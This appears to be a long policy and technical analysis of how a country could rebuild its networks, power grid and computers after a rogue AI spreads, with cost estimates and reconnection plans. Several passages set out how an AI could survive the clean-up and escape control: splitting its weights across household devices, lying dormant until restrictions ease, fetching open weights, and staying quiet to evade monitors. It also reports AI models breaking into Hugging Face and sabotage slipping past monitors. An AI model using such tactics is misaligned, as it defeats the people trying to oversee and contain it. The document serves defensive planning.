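If *A* is clean, it also does what its source code specifies, so *A* and *A*₁ must produce the same output from the same input. *A* was originally made by compiling its own source, so *A*₂ should match it bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ, unless *T* contains the same trick. The second compiler doesn't have to be faultless. It can be slow, obscure or thirty years old, and an old one is better because an attacker is less likely to have thought of it. Wheeler ran the test on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. The test also exposed a compiler with a deliberate trick of this kind.

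A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source, but somebody still has to read the source. In 2024 a developer found a back door in xz, a compression tool in many versions of Linux. A trusted contributor had hidden part of it in test files that nobody had reason to read.

Wheeler's test works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same result. Ordinary software often fails this requirement because the compiler adds the date or a folder name. **Reproducible builds** projects remove such differences. Several independent teams can then compile a program on different machines and compare hashes, and an attacker would have to corrupt all of their builds in the same way to avoid detection. Debian, a free operating system that many servers use, can reproduce well over 90% of its packages in tests. For commercial software with secret source code, usually only the maker could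 run this check.

Software can also be rebuilt from almost nothing. In 2023, developers of Guix, another free operating system, showed that they could build its more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program, which is small enough for one person to check by hand. The program turns typed digits into machine code, which is just enough to build a slightly better tool. That tool builds another, and after many steps the result is a modern compiler. The computer that runs the first step still needs a processor, firmware and usually an operating system, all of which must be trusted. Using several old computers of different makes would reduce the trust placed in any one of them.

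All this takes little work compared with the rest of the clean-up, because the work doesn't grow with the number of machines. A few teams could build a compiler and an operating system, compare their results and read out the hashes over the radio. Everyone else would only need to check that their copy matched. The difficulty is covering all the software a country needs. A country that rebuilt this way would have clean servers and web browsers within weeks, but perhaps nothing to run its payroll or its X-ray machines.

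### What machine-checked proofs add

A program can match its source exactly and still contain the mistake that let the AI in. Rebuilding from clean originals brings back all the old weaknesses, and an AI that has survived somewhere can use them again. Patches remove the known weaknesses, and a mathematical proof can go further by ruling out a whole class of mistakes.

Until recently such proofs took too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude found bugs in some of the libraries and had to fix them first. One result, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that single-threaded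 test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a separate program checks each step and rejects any proof with a gap. That program can be small enough for experts to examine and rebuild from source. People could therefore use AI to help secure the new networks even if they had good reason to distrust it, as long as they read carefully what each proof claims.

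These claims are narrow. A proof that a library never misuses memory doesn't rule out a stolen password, a wrong setting or a flaw in the thousands of programs that use the library. The RISC-V result covers only inputs up to a certain size and programs that do one thing at a time. Proofs about source code, unlike proofs about the finished machine code, also require trusting the compiler. And 123 libraries are a small part of what a hospital or a bank runs, though they can be chosen well. The natural place to start would be the code that checks signatures, unpacks updates and reads files from outside, since every rebuilt machine depends on it.

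### When to replace the hardware

When a device may be infected and nobody can read or rewrite its firmware without relying on the device itself, the only sure remedy is to replace it. Attackers began breaking into email filters made by the security company Barracuda in October 2022, more than seven months before anyone noticed. Barracuda first released a patch, then in June 2023 told owners of compromised devices to replace them even if they had installed it. The FBI later gave the same advice.

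Gruetzemacher goes furthest, and suggests that replacing the network and computing infrastructure would give "nearly complete confidence" that the AI was gone. He doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage already threatened humanity's existence. A whole country couldn't buy that many machines quickly, so the computers that sign software updates, store the backups or run the recovery rooms should be replaced first, followed by the routers at the core of the network. There are relatively few of these, and an AI hidden in one could undo the cleaning of thousands of others. For ordinary office PCs, rewriting the start-up firmware and reinstalling everything is a reasonable compromise, though some risk remains. Owners might as well throw away cheap household devices such as a $55 TV box, because an hour of a technician's time costs more.

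New hardware isn't necessarily clean either. Factories copy firmware onto their products from their own computers, so if the AI has reached those computers, every new machine could arrive infected. Equipment that left the factory before the AI existed and has stayed switched off since is safer, so a ten-year-old computer in a sealed box may be a better choice for a recovery room than the latest model. Warehouses, school storerooms and phone companies' spare-parts shelves contain a good deal of this older equipment.

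## Restarting in order and reconnecting without reinfection

Once technicians have clean machines, they have to switch them on in the right order, then connect them to each other without letting the AI back in. A hospital or power station can run long before anyone reconnects it to the rest of the country, so a government can restart services quickly and still take its time over reconnecting them.

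### What comes back first

Each service can restart only after the ones it depends on. Power and telecoms depend on each other, so a few conversations have to rely on batteries and handheld radios until the grid returns.

| Order | What comes back | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power | Everything else needs it, and backup generators are using up their fuel |
| 2 | Basic voice and radio | Engineers restoring the grid have to talk to each other, so this starts on batteries alongside the power |
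| 3 | Time signals | Logins and certificates fail when clocks disagree |
| 4 | Identity and keys | Staff shouldn't accept a command over a network until they can tell who sent it |
| 5 | Routing and naming | Rebuilt sites can now find each other and check that a route is genuine |
| 6 | Payments | Banks need all of the above, and suppliers need to be paid |
| 7 | Logistics | Ordering systems connect thousands of companies, which have to be online and able to pay |
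| 8 | Everything else | Most of it can wait, and each new service gives the AI another way in |

Engineers need new passwords and keys before the routers carry any traffic, and they should collect them in person. An AI that has spent months inside a network may hold thousands of administrators' passwords, and it could use them to log in to a clean router as soon as it could reach one. If checking an engineer's identity and handing over a key took ten minutes, 100 desks could deal with 10,000 engineers in about 17 hours.

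The rest of the order is less strict. Lorries will have been running from paper lists all along, so "logistics" here means the computers that plan deliveries. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own servers can restart the servers as soon as they are clean and have power.

Companies' AI models and the sites that publish open weights should be the last services in the final group to come back online. An agent made of a few text files can do nothing until it finds a model to rent. If those sites were already back, a small program that survived the clean-up might download a complete set of weights on its first day online.

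### Restarting a dead power grid

Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any, so after a total blackout they can't start by themselves. A few can, and engineers use these for a black start:

1. Staff open the circuit breakers across the dead grid, so that returning power reaches only the equipment they choose.
2. They start a generator that needs no outside supply, such as a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with its own diesel engine.
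3. They connect it to the next power station along a prepared route, called a cranking path, and use its electricity to start that station.
4. They reconnect customers in small blocks. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and a block that is too large can stop the generators again.
5. The stations and their customers now form an electrical island. When two islands have the same voltage and their alternating currents are in step, engineers close the breaker between them.

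The best recent example is the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The two grids collapsed at 12:33 in less than 90 seconds, cutting off more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. They collapsed because a fast rise in voltage made generators disconnect one after another. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes this to many interacting factors. The Spanish operator ruled out a cyberattack, so engineers had no reason to suspect that an intruder was falsifying their instruments.

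The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), used power from France to bring its first substation back after ten minutes. Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) report in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* that France went on to supply up to 2 gigawatts and Morocco 0.9, when Spain's normal demand at that hour was about 25. Gas plants more than doubled their output, while the nuclear plants did not take part in the restart.

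| Time since the collapse | Progress |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | First Spanish substation live |
| 1 hour | Link between France and Catalonia back in service |
| 3 hours | Eight black-start islands running in Spain |
| 6 hours | Portugal rejoins the continental grid through Spain |
| 10½ hours | 51% of Spanish demand met |
| 12 hours | Portuguese transmission grid restored |
| 15½ hours | All Spanish transmission substations live |
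| 18½ hours | 99.95% of Spanish demand met |

The figure of eight islands comes from Power Peak Digest. Portugal is the better model for a country that can't rely on its neighbours. According to the investigators' slides in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Portugal began restoring power with black starts at two of its own plants, whereas Spain began with power from France and Morocco. But Portugal had help from Spain later in the day.

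Black starts are unreliable even when nobody is interfering. Attempts failed in at least six parts of Spain, including Galicia and Andalusia, and engineers had to restore those areas from neighbouring ones. Phones failed at generators and local distribution companies. Solar panels that nobody could control made some electrical islands unstable. Power Magazine reports that the investigators want realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks. A country that had deliberately shut down its phone companies would need it for much longer.

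By 31 December 2026, Britain's electricity system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days when restarting the grid, according to NESO's *Assurance Framework 2026–27*. The operator has contracts with 27 generators to help do this.

### If the control systems are infected

Grid operators normally monitor and switch substations through remote control systems. FERC (2017), the American energy regulator, asked eight power companies whether they could carry out a black start, which means restarting the grid after a total blackout, without those systems. All eight said they could. They would send staff to read the instruments and operate the switches by hand, while the generators' own operators kept the frequency steady. They expected the work to take longer, especially in the later stages, and to depend heavily on voice calls. FERC recommended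 that they check whether backup power at key substations would last long enough. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from plans and interviews, and FERC had chosen volunteer companies it considered competent.

An intruder can also make instruments give false readings. *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), from the US military research agency DARPA, explains that a screen might show that a substation had power when it didn't, so nobody would think to restore it. Between 2017 and 2020, DARPA ran seven exercises, most of them on Plum Island, off New York, in which power companies' staff tried to black-start a small real grid while a team of hackers attacked it. The programme manager told E&E News that in one exercise the organisers let participants make progress and then "beat them back down". The last exercise took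 five days and involved three mock power companies. By then utility and National Guard staff could run the new tools themselves, and the tools could detect attacks. T&D World notes that nobody has had to attempt such a restart for real.

The Iberian times are therefore close to a best case for a grid whose controls might be infected. Spain has 680 transmission substations. If a team needed one day to inspect each one and disconnect its remote controls, 100 teams would need about a week to finish, and the restart could not safely reach every region until then. A country that had isolated its grid in time, as CISA recommends, would avoid most of this delay.

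### Reconnecting one zone at a time

The companies in FERC's study also said they might keep restored areas running as separate islands if a cyberattack had disabled their controls and they weren't sure the problem was gone. A second failure would then black out only one area.

The same approach suits computer networks. A zone is a group of machines that can do something useful by itself, such as the machines at a hospital or a water company. Technicians rebuild the zone offline, switch it on and watch it. They then open one narrow link to another zone, widen it if nothing goes wrong, and cut the link at any sign of the AI.

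| Step | Evidence that would justify it | Reason to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the zone on, without outside links | Technicians have listed every machine and rebuilt or replaced it | Someone finds a machine that isn't on the list |
| Open a narrow link | For several weeks, staff could explain every connection inside the zone, and a harmless imitation of the AI set off the alarms | Staff see a connection they can't explain |
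| Widen the link | The filter has blocked every forged message in tests | Someone tries to log in with a password from before the cut |
| Merge two zones | An outside team has taken apart a random sample of machines in both and found nothing | Anyone confirms a copy in either zone |

A narrow link carries only a limited amount of data, all of it in a fixed format. A low daily limit keeps out model weights but not an agent's text files, so the link should also reject free text. Where information only needs to flow one way, as when a power station reports its output, engineers can install hardware that physically cannot send anything back.

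Old passwords can help detect surviving copies of the AI. Once every employee has a new password, nobody has a legitimate reason to use an old one, so a login attempt with one suggests that a copy survived or that an employee used it by mistake. Decoy machines that no employee uses work in the same way.

Gruetzemacher argues that automatic circuit-breakers should fail safe, disconnecting the network if they are compromised. For example, a link could shut off every night unless two people in different buildings renewed it. False alarms would be common. With 100 zones and a 1% daily chance of a false alarm in each, an average of one zone would be cut off each day, so people would need to be able to live with a few hours of isolation.

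The order in which zones are merged greatly affects how long reconnection takes. Suppose a country has 64 zones and watches each merger for two weeks. Adding one zone at a time would take 126 weeks. Merging in pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on would take six rounds, or 12 weeks. But in the last round, a single missed copy of the AI could reach the whole country. The filters between the original zones should therefore stay in place after the merger, even though they will slow everyone down.

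### Why a quiet network may still be infected

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rebuilt zone still contains a copy, and that an active copy has a 5% chance each day of doing something the monitors notice. The chance that it stays unnoticed for 30 days is 0.95^30, or 21%. After 30 quiet days, the probability that the zone is infected has fallen to

0.2 × 0.21 / (0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

After 60 days, the probability that a copy remains would be about 1%. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate how waiting can help if the copy does something detectable before the zone reconnects. If it does nothing until then, its daily chance of detection is zero, and the probability is still 20% after a year without a detection.

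Taking machines apart gives better evidence because it can find a copy that is doing nothing, provided the inspectors know how to recognise one. But if they examine 300 randomly chosen machines and find no copy, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% are infected. In a zone of 10,000 machines, almost 100 could still have a copy.

Defenders can also try to provoke a dormant copy of the AI into acting. They could move some of the rebuilt machines to a laboratory, set the clocks forward and connect them to an imitation of the reopened internet that includes news that the emergency is over. Any machine that then starts searching for other copies is infected. An AI might recognise the imitation and stay dormant, so a negative result would be only moderately reassuring.

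### How fast missed copies grow back

If 100 copies survive and their number doubles every three days, reaching a million takes log₂(1,000,000 / 100) ≈ 13.3 doublings, or about 40 days. Finding 99 of the 100 would delay this by only about 20 days. Better searching therefore adds little delay unless it finds every copy or something else slows the growth.

An infection dies out if each copy produces fewer than one successor on average before someone removes it. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, *R*. If a copy produces *b* successors a day and survives for *D* days on average, then

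*R* = *bD*

Suppose technicians take 30 days on average to remove a copy, yet the number still doubles every three days. The net growth is ln 2 / 3 ≈ 0.23 per copy per day. Another 1/30 ≈ 0.03 is needed to replace the copies that technicians remove, so *b* is about 0.26 and *R* is about 7.9. Patching lowers *b* because more of the AI's attempts hit machines it can't enter. If it picks targets at random, patching half of the vulnerable machines halves *R*:

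| Vulnerable machines patched | *R* | What happens to 100 missed copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | A million in about 40 days |
| 50% | 4.0 | A million in about 93 days |
| 80% | 1.6 | A million in about 15 months |
| 90% | 0.8 | They produce about 380 more, then die out |
| 95% | 0.4 | They produce about 65 more, then die out |

The AI's copies would eventually die out if more than about 87% of machines were patched. Removing copies faster would reduce the patching needed. Without any patching, technicians would have to remove copies within 3.8 days on average, but if they had patched half the machines they would have about a week. So a country doesn't have to find every active copy before it reconnects, as long as patching and removal keep the remaining copies from replacing themselves.

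This is the most hopeful result in the operation, but it depends on two weak assumptions. The first is that a patch keeps the AI out of a machine. The worm in the June study chose a different attack for each machine, so fixing one weakness might lower *b* by much less than the table suggests. The second is that the average applies everywhere, but *R* can be well above one among machines that nobody looks after even when it is well below one across the country.

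### Infections that lasted for years

On a neglected machine, *D* can be several years. A copy that nobody removes for six years needs to infect only one other machine in that time to replace itself. Several old worms seem to have survived roughly this way.

Conficker appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, and infected up to 15 million Windows machines. It could also spread on USB sticks. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, noted that several organisations cleaned their machines only to see them reinfected after a restart. In 2009, defenders took over the internet addresses that the worm contacted for instructions, and its makers later abandoned it.

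*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the traffic to those addresses to measure how fast countries cleaned up their infected machines. After six years, nearly a million were still infected. Several countries had national centres to help people clean their computers, but the study found no evidence that these had made a difference. Much of the variation between countries correlated with how developed their computing was and how much unlicensed software people used. Some internet providers may have thought a worm that nobody controlled wasn't worth removing. But according to The Register (2015), about 284,000 of the infected machines also carried GameOver Zeus, which criminals used to steal banking passwords.

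The Conficker worm was still spreading in 2017, when the security firm Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections (CyberScoop, *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*). *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes ordinary malware deeply embedded in old Windows computers in factories and critical infrastructure. The owners often can't patch these machines, and many are only now installing the monitoring that reveals the infections. Conficker has no controller and can't adapt, yet it has survived eighteen years of ordinary maintenance, although a government facing a rogue AI would presumably make a greater effort to remove it.

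In 2016 the Mirai malware took over about 600,000 cameras, routers and video recorders by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. It lived only in memory, so switching a device off and on removed it, but a device that kept its old password could be reinfected within minutes. Cleaning a device without fixing the weakness that let the intruder in therefore barely affects *R*, the average number of devices that each infected device goes on to infect. Mirai's creators published its code, and other people have kept building new versions, even after the creators pleaded guilty.

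Replacing a device is sometimes faster than repairing it. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of the satellite company Viasat and sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of customers' modems. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though they kept generating power. The modems could no longer go online to receive a repair. Viasat said that a factory could restore them, but it sent out almost 30,000 new ones in the first few weeks because this was faster. Viasat had a customer list and couriers that were still operating, but a country replacing millions of devices would have no complete list of who needed them and, at first, only a limited delivery service.

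### Copies that wait for the all-clear

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before the AI is gone "essentially resets the clock". In his scenario, the AI's weights are hidden in pieces on household devices, and a small program monitors the news and holds passwords to those devices. Once restrictions ease, the program reassembles the weights and gives the model a prompt the AI wrote before the networks went down. The AI is then running again, with information about how its first attempt failed. Gruetzemacher concedes that it might run extremely slowly.

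Storage would not be a serious obstacle to a rogue AI trying to survive the clean-up. If a compressed 13-gigabyte model were split into 15 pieces of just under a gigabyte, with each copy of a piece on a separate device, it could survive a clean-up that reached 90% of devices. With ten copies of each piece, the chance that at least one copy of every piece survives is (1 − 0.9^10)^15, or about 0.2%. With 50 copies of each, on 750 devices in total, the chance is 93%. An error-correcting code that can rebuild the model from any 15 pieces would cut the number of devices needed for the same chance to about 210. Searching harder for the pieces is therefore unlikely to prevent the model from being rebuilt.

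Getting the devices to work together would be harder. The program would have to reach devices in hundreds of homes, using passwords that still work after the clean-up. Home routers normally refuse connections from outside, so two infected devices in different homes would usually need a server elsewhere to connect them. Defenders could watch for these connections or block them. Gruetzemacher notes that collecting so many passwords would take long-term planning and great skill in hacking or persuasion. The reassembled model might also be too slow to do much at first, because devices spread across a city would have slower connections than Anthropic's 15 TV boxes. The AI would probably have to find a machine with a good graphics processor before it became dangerous again.

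A simpler version of the scenario seems more likely to succeed. The program could use a timer instead of reading the news, and download a published open-weight model instead of reassembling its own. It would then need only one surviving device and an open connection to a site that hosts weights. Such sites should therefore return last, and defenders should expect the riskiest period to begin when the public hears that the danger has passed. Lifting restrictions in different zones on different, unannounced dates would make the timing harder to guess and limit the damage from a wrong decision.

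Gruetzemacher's one certain remedy is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely. Society could begin to recover with power restored and consumer devices still offline, even if copies of the AI remained on those devices. He admits that people would be very tempted to switch everything back on, since the AI would probably keep quiet.

### What to do about home devices

TV boxes, cameras and smart appliances present nearly every difficulty at once, and some are infected before they are sold. NCSC Ireland, the national cybersecurity agency, reports that the criminal network BADBOX 2.0 contains millions of such devices, and that the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines, has redirected traffic from nearly three million of them to its own servers. This cuts the devices off from the criminals but leaves the malware on them.

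**Blocking** is the quickest option. An internet provider can stop a device's traffic within hours, at little cost, and can undo the block if it was a mistake. Ordinary malware often stops being useful once it loses contact with its controller. Defenders can sometimes interrupt infected machines even when they receive commands from one another. The US Justice Department and its partners did this to a network called Sality in September 2026, according to Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage*. But an AI that runs on the devices may have no separate controller to cut off. The provider also usually sees a home as a single address, so it may have to choose between letting a suspicious TV box through and disconnecting the whole household. Even if the box is blocked, it can still infect a laptop on the same home network.

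A **recall** removes the device altogether. Replacing three million boxes at $55 each would cost $165 million, far less than a national shutdown. Getting people to take part would be harder. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission said consumers had returned about 6% of recalled products or had them repaired. At that rate, more than 2.8 million of the boxes would still be in people's homes. Paying owners $100 for a $55 box would probably help, but it wouldn't reach those who have forgotten they own one.

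Under **permanent exclusion**, a device could go online only if its maker showed that its firmware was genuine and that it would receive updates. Other devices could still work inside the home but would never rejoin the internet. This deals with forgotten devices, which would stay offline by default. It would also be intrusive and hard to enforce. Owners could connect a banned camera through a phone, and some people rely on connected alarms or medical equipment that might fail the test. Barnett and colleagues list restrictions on consumer computing among the ways to halt dangerous AI, and hope that governments could exempt home computers unless advanced models had already spread. They also say the technology for such restrictions lacks even working prototypes.

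A sensible policy would use all three at different times. At first, providers would block every home device except a short list of medical and safety equipment that technicians had checked. Owners could reconnect their phones and laptops after reinstalling the software. The government would then buy back the cheapest and oldest devices, and manufacturers would have perhaps a year to show that the rest could be trusted. Any device model that had not passed by then would stay offline permanently.

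## Total time, total cost and when disconnection is worth it

No government has disconnected and rebuilt a whole country's networks, so any estimate of the total time and cost has to combine records of smaller recoveries with a good deal of guesswork. The estimates here assume the electricity stays on. If the grid fails too, the costs rise well beyond these ranges.

### How many machines one person can rebuild in a day

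A simple sum makes the manual work look quick. If a country has 100 million computers, and 200,000 technicians each rebuild 20 a day, they finish in 25 days:

days = machines / (technicians × machines per technician per day)

The number of technicians can be checked against the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts about 900,000 computer support specialists, and 100 million is a plausible number of work computers for the United States. The rate of twenty machines a day per technician is harder to defend, because it allows only 24 minutes for each. That is enough to delete one faulty file, as in the CrowdStrike repairs, but probably too little to wipe a computer, reinstall everything and check that it works.

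Maersk's recovery gives a more realistic rate. The company reinstalled 49,000 PCs and servers in ten days, or 4,900 a day. That is about 2.5 machines per person per day for its internal team of 2,000. If Adam Banks is right that 10,000 outsiders also helped, the rate falls to about 0.4. Both rates include time spent on travel, waiting and some testing, because they divide the total number of machines by the number of people involved.

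| Machines per person per day | Where the rate comes from | 100 million machines, 200,000 people | 100 million machines, 900,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Assumption | 25 days | 6 days |
| 2.5 | Maersk's internal team | 200 days | 44 days |
| 0.4 | Maersk's team and outside helpers | 1,250 days | 278 days |

A working core, meaning basic phones, payments, hospitals and deliveries, would need far fewer machines. If it needed 5% of them, 900,000 people could rebuild those 5 million in 2 to 14 days. So a general shortage of workers would probably not delay the core for long. The shortage of specialists and the search for clean backups would delay it more.

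The supply of new hardware is a separate limit. Factories worldwide ship almost five million computers a week, and the United States normally buys about 1.2 million of them.

| Share of machines to replace | United States, 100 million machines | World, 1 billion machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 20% | 17 weeks | 40 weeks |
| All | 83 weeks | 200 weeks |

A rich country could shorten its wait by outbidding others, but this wouldn't shorten the wait for the world as a whole. Factories can't speed up much in the first months, because an advanced chip takes about three months to make. In a worldwide rebuild, the factories would also have to clean their own computers before making anything, so the estimates in the right-hand column are optimistic.

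### Why daily costs can't be multiplied over months

Most published figures for the cost of losing the internet come from multiplying a country's daily output by the digital economy's share of it, as Factnameh did for Iran. NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* builds on methods of this kind and describes its results as rough estimates. Voidly's *Cost of an internet shutdown* (2026) assumes a share of 10% where it has no better figure. For the United States, which produces about $31 trillion a year, or $85 billion a day, a 10% share gives a cost of $8.5 billion a day.

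Different methods give very different estimates of what a shutdown costs. The Internet Society's *Removing links to the NetLoss Calculator* (2026) explains why the organisation stopped promoting its own tool, which put Iran's losses at $1 million a day when the media were reporting $30–40 million. In June its staff were still looking for the cause. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) cites an estimate of $19.7 billion for 28 blackouts in 2025, or about $700 million each. That total is of limited use here because governments ordered the blackouts to control people and mostly tried to keep their economies running.

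The formula leaves out non-digital businesses that can't work without a network, such as a supermarket whose tills have failed. It also treats every day as equally expensive, and there is good evidence against that from power cuts. *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions* (Baik, LaCommare and colleagues, 2025) used 739 valid survey answers from homes, businesses and public bodies in Puerto Rico. It estimated that a power cut across the whole territory would cost customers $1 billion for one day, $5 billion for 14 days and $29 billion for 30.

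Multiplying the first day's cost by 14 would therefore overestimate the cost of a 14-day cut by a factor of almost three. The first day is expensive because equipment and materials are damaged immediately. Costs then rise more slowly because people adapt, and more than half of the customers had backup generators. Later, costs accelerate as businesses lose more revenue than the generators can offset. The US disaster agency FEMA uses a flat daily rate, which Baik and colleagues found too high for cuts of 2 to 26 days and too low for longer ones.

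Extending their curve doesn't work either. The estimate grows nearly sixfold between day 14 and day 30, and at that pace it would reach about $21 trillion by day 90, on an island that produces roughly $120 billion a year. Respondents also had to imagine a one-day cut to one neighbourhood, a 14-day cut to a region and a 30-day cut to the whole territory, so some of the acceleration may come from the larger area. The estimates leave out deaths, grid repairs and losses among businesses that still had power.

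Estimates for systemic cyberattacks come only from models. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack that disables a major payments system. They estimated that world output would be $3.5 trillion lower over five years, ranging from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. Lloyd's put the chance of the mildest version within five years at 3.3% and that of the most extreme at 0.12%. Insurers have an interest in such scenarios because they sell cover against them, but the model does include slow recovery and knock-on effects, which the daily figures leave out.

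### Three estimates

American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks* recommends varying the initial loss, the pace of recovery and the links between sectors to see which of them changes the result most. A rough version of this needs only four numbers. Let *Y* be daily output, *s* the share of it that stops until a working core returns, *t*₁ the day the core returns and *t*₂ the day nearly everything works. Suppose that a quarter of the loss remains once the core is back, and that this remainder shrinks steadily to zero. Then the cost is

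*C* = *Y* × *s* × [*t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁)/8]

The eighth is half of a quarter, because a loss that shrinks steadily to zero averages half its starting value.

| | Working core | Near-full service | Share of output lost at first | Cost | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sector in the United States | 1–10 weeks | 3–12 months | 0.5–5% | $7–450 billion | How much other businesses depend on the sector |
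| The whole United States, with clean trading partners | 3 weeks to 4 months | 9 months to 3 years | 20–50% | $0.9–10 trillion | How fast people can rebuild machines and applications |
| The world | 2–12 months | 2–10 years | 30–60% | $14–150 trillion | Whether any large manufacturing region stays clean |

The times for **one sector** come almost directly from the organisations that rebuilt after attacks. Those organisations took between three days and ten weeks to restore their first core services, and a sector could buy help from anyone outside it. The share of output lost is a weak part of the estimate because it depends on the sector. A week without card payments would cost far more than a week without universities' computers.

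For a whole country, the shorter recovery times assume that the grid was isolated beforehand and that technicians reinstalled systems as fast as Maersk's internal team did. They would then need about six weeks for the machines, three or four months for the applications, as in Ireland, and around three months to reconnect zones in pairs. The upper limit of three years is how long the British Library took to recover. Between the low and high estimates, the difference in recovery time changes the cost by a factor of 4.6, and the difference in the share of output lost changes it by a factor of 2.5.

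The estimate for **the world** is little better than a guess. The upper figure exceeds annual world output, which is about $120 trillion, and hunger would matter more than money long before losses reached that level. The lower figure is close to Lloyd's most extreme scenario, which is some evidence that it isn't absurd.

### Matching the response to the threat

Gruetzemacher sorts responses to a loss of control into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

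- **Class 0** goes no further than one facility. Staff monitor more closely, isolate particular systems or stop the AI at one data centre.
- **Class 1** restricts data centres, networks and robots more widely. Cutting a country's networks while keeping its electricity on belongs here.
- **Class 2** shuts down power and production as well. He would reserve it for the threat that humanity is about to lose power over its own future.

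He expects a sudden jump between the first two classes, because an AI that has left one data centre has probably spread to many other places, not just two or three. He also warns that Class 1 works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. An AI that runs on household devices may not depend on such infrastructure.

The right response depends on the kind of incident as well as its size. Some losses of control would be accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene. For these he wants circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like those on stock exchanges. Against an AI that resists, people should decide each step deliberately and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

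His rule for choosing a class is that the incident should have done about as much damage as the response would do. If a network cut would cost $2 trillion, damage from the incident should have reached that order of magnitude first. This is a sensible guard against overreaction, but applying it only to damage that has already happened would be dangerous. If losses were doubling every week, a government that waited for $2 trillion of damage would face another $2 trillion within seven days, and the AI would be in many more places by then. The rule also doesn't account for whether the response would work.

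AI companies' own emergency plans nearly all belong to Class 0. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes how OpenAI changed its procedure after its models broke into Hugging Face. If an AI monitor flags an agent as dangerous, staff on duty must now pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether its monitors notice sabotage. In ten trials of 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to catch, the monitors missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight.

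The software company MuleSoft sells a switch that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company's account. The switch also blocks the passwords the agent needs. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should work only with a valid licence, so that withholding the licence would disable them. Neither measure would help once an AI was running on captured computers with ordinary chips. Scribner notes that strong AI systems run across many machines, so unplugging one would not stop them.

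Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an agent stops if nobody reaches a decision in time, and governments could copy this default. Pausing an agent for an afternoon does little harm, so stopping it by default is reasonable even on weak evidence, but the same default would be reckless for a national network cut.

### When disconnecting pays

Expected costs give a more precise rule than comparing damage. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *d* the amount by which disconnecting lowers the chance of catastrophe when the threat is real. Disconnecting costs *C* either way and saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so it pays when

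*p* > *C* / (*d* × *L*)

Suppose that disconnecting costs $2 trillion, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and disconnecting lowers the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points if the threat is real. The threshold is then 2 / (0.3 × 100), or about 7%, so a government could be right to disconnect even when the threat is much more likely to be false than real.

The $2 trillion estimate is near the low end of the range for the United States. At $0.9 trillion the threshold falls to 3%, and at $10 trillion it rises to 33%. For a worldwide disconnection, even the lowest estimate, $14 trillion, gives a threshold of 47%. Above $30 trillion, disconnecting would not be worth it even if the threat were certainly real, unless the catastrophe would cost more than $100 trillion or disconnecting were more effective than assumed. A worldwide disconnection therefore makes sense only against a threat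 to a large part of humanity, while a national one is justified in many more cases.

The result depends heavily on *d*, which nobody has measured. Vermeer proposes that a nuclear pulse should be used against a rogue AI only if it would harm the AI's chances more than people's ability to keep fighting it, and the same test applies to disconnection. Disconnecting slows the AI's copies, but it also takes away the defenders' phones, tools and software updates. If disconnecting lowered the chance of catastrophe by only five percentage points, the threshold in the example would be 40%.

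### Deaths, false alarms and countries that refuse

**Deaths** would change the calculation only slightly if electricity and water kept running. The earlier estimate, based on ransomware attacks, was slightly over 2,000 deaths among older American hospital patients. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million, so 2,000 deaths would add about $26 billion to the $2 trillion. Even ten times as many deaths would change the threshold very little.

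If the cut led to power failures like Puerto Rico's in 2017, the same death rate would mean about 300,000 deaths in the United States. Valued at $13 million each, those deaths would add almost $4 trillion to the cost and raise the threshold from 7% to about 20%. Leaving them out would value them at zero, though many people would object to putting any price on them. The comparison also shows how much the threshold depends on whether the grid keeps working.

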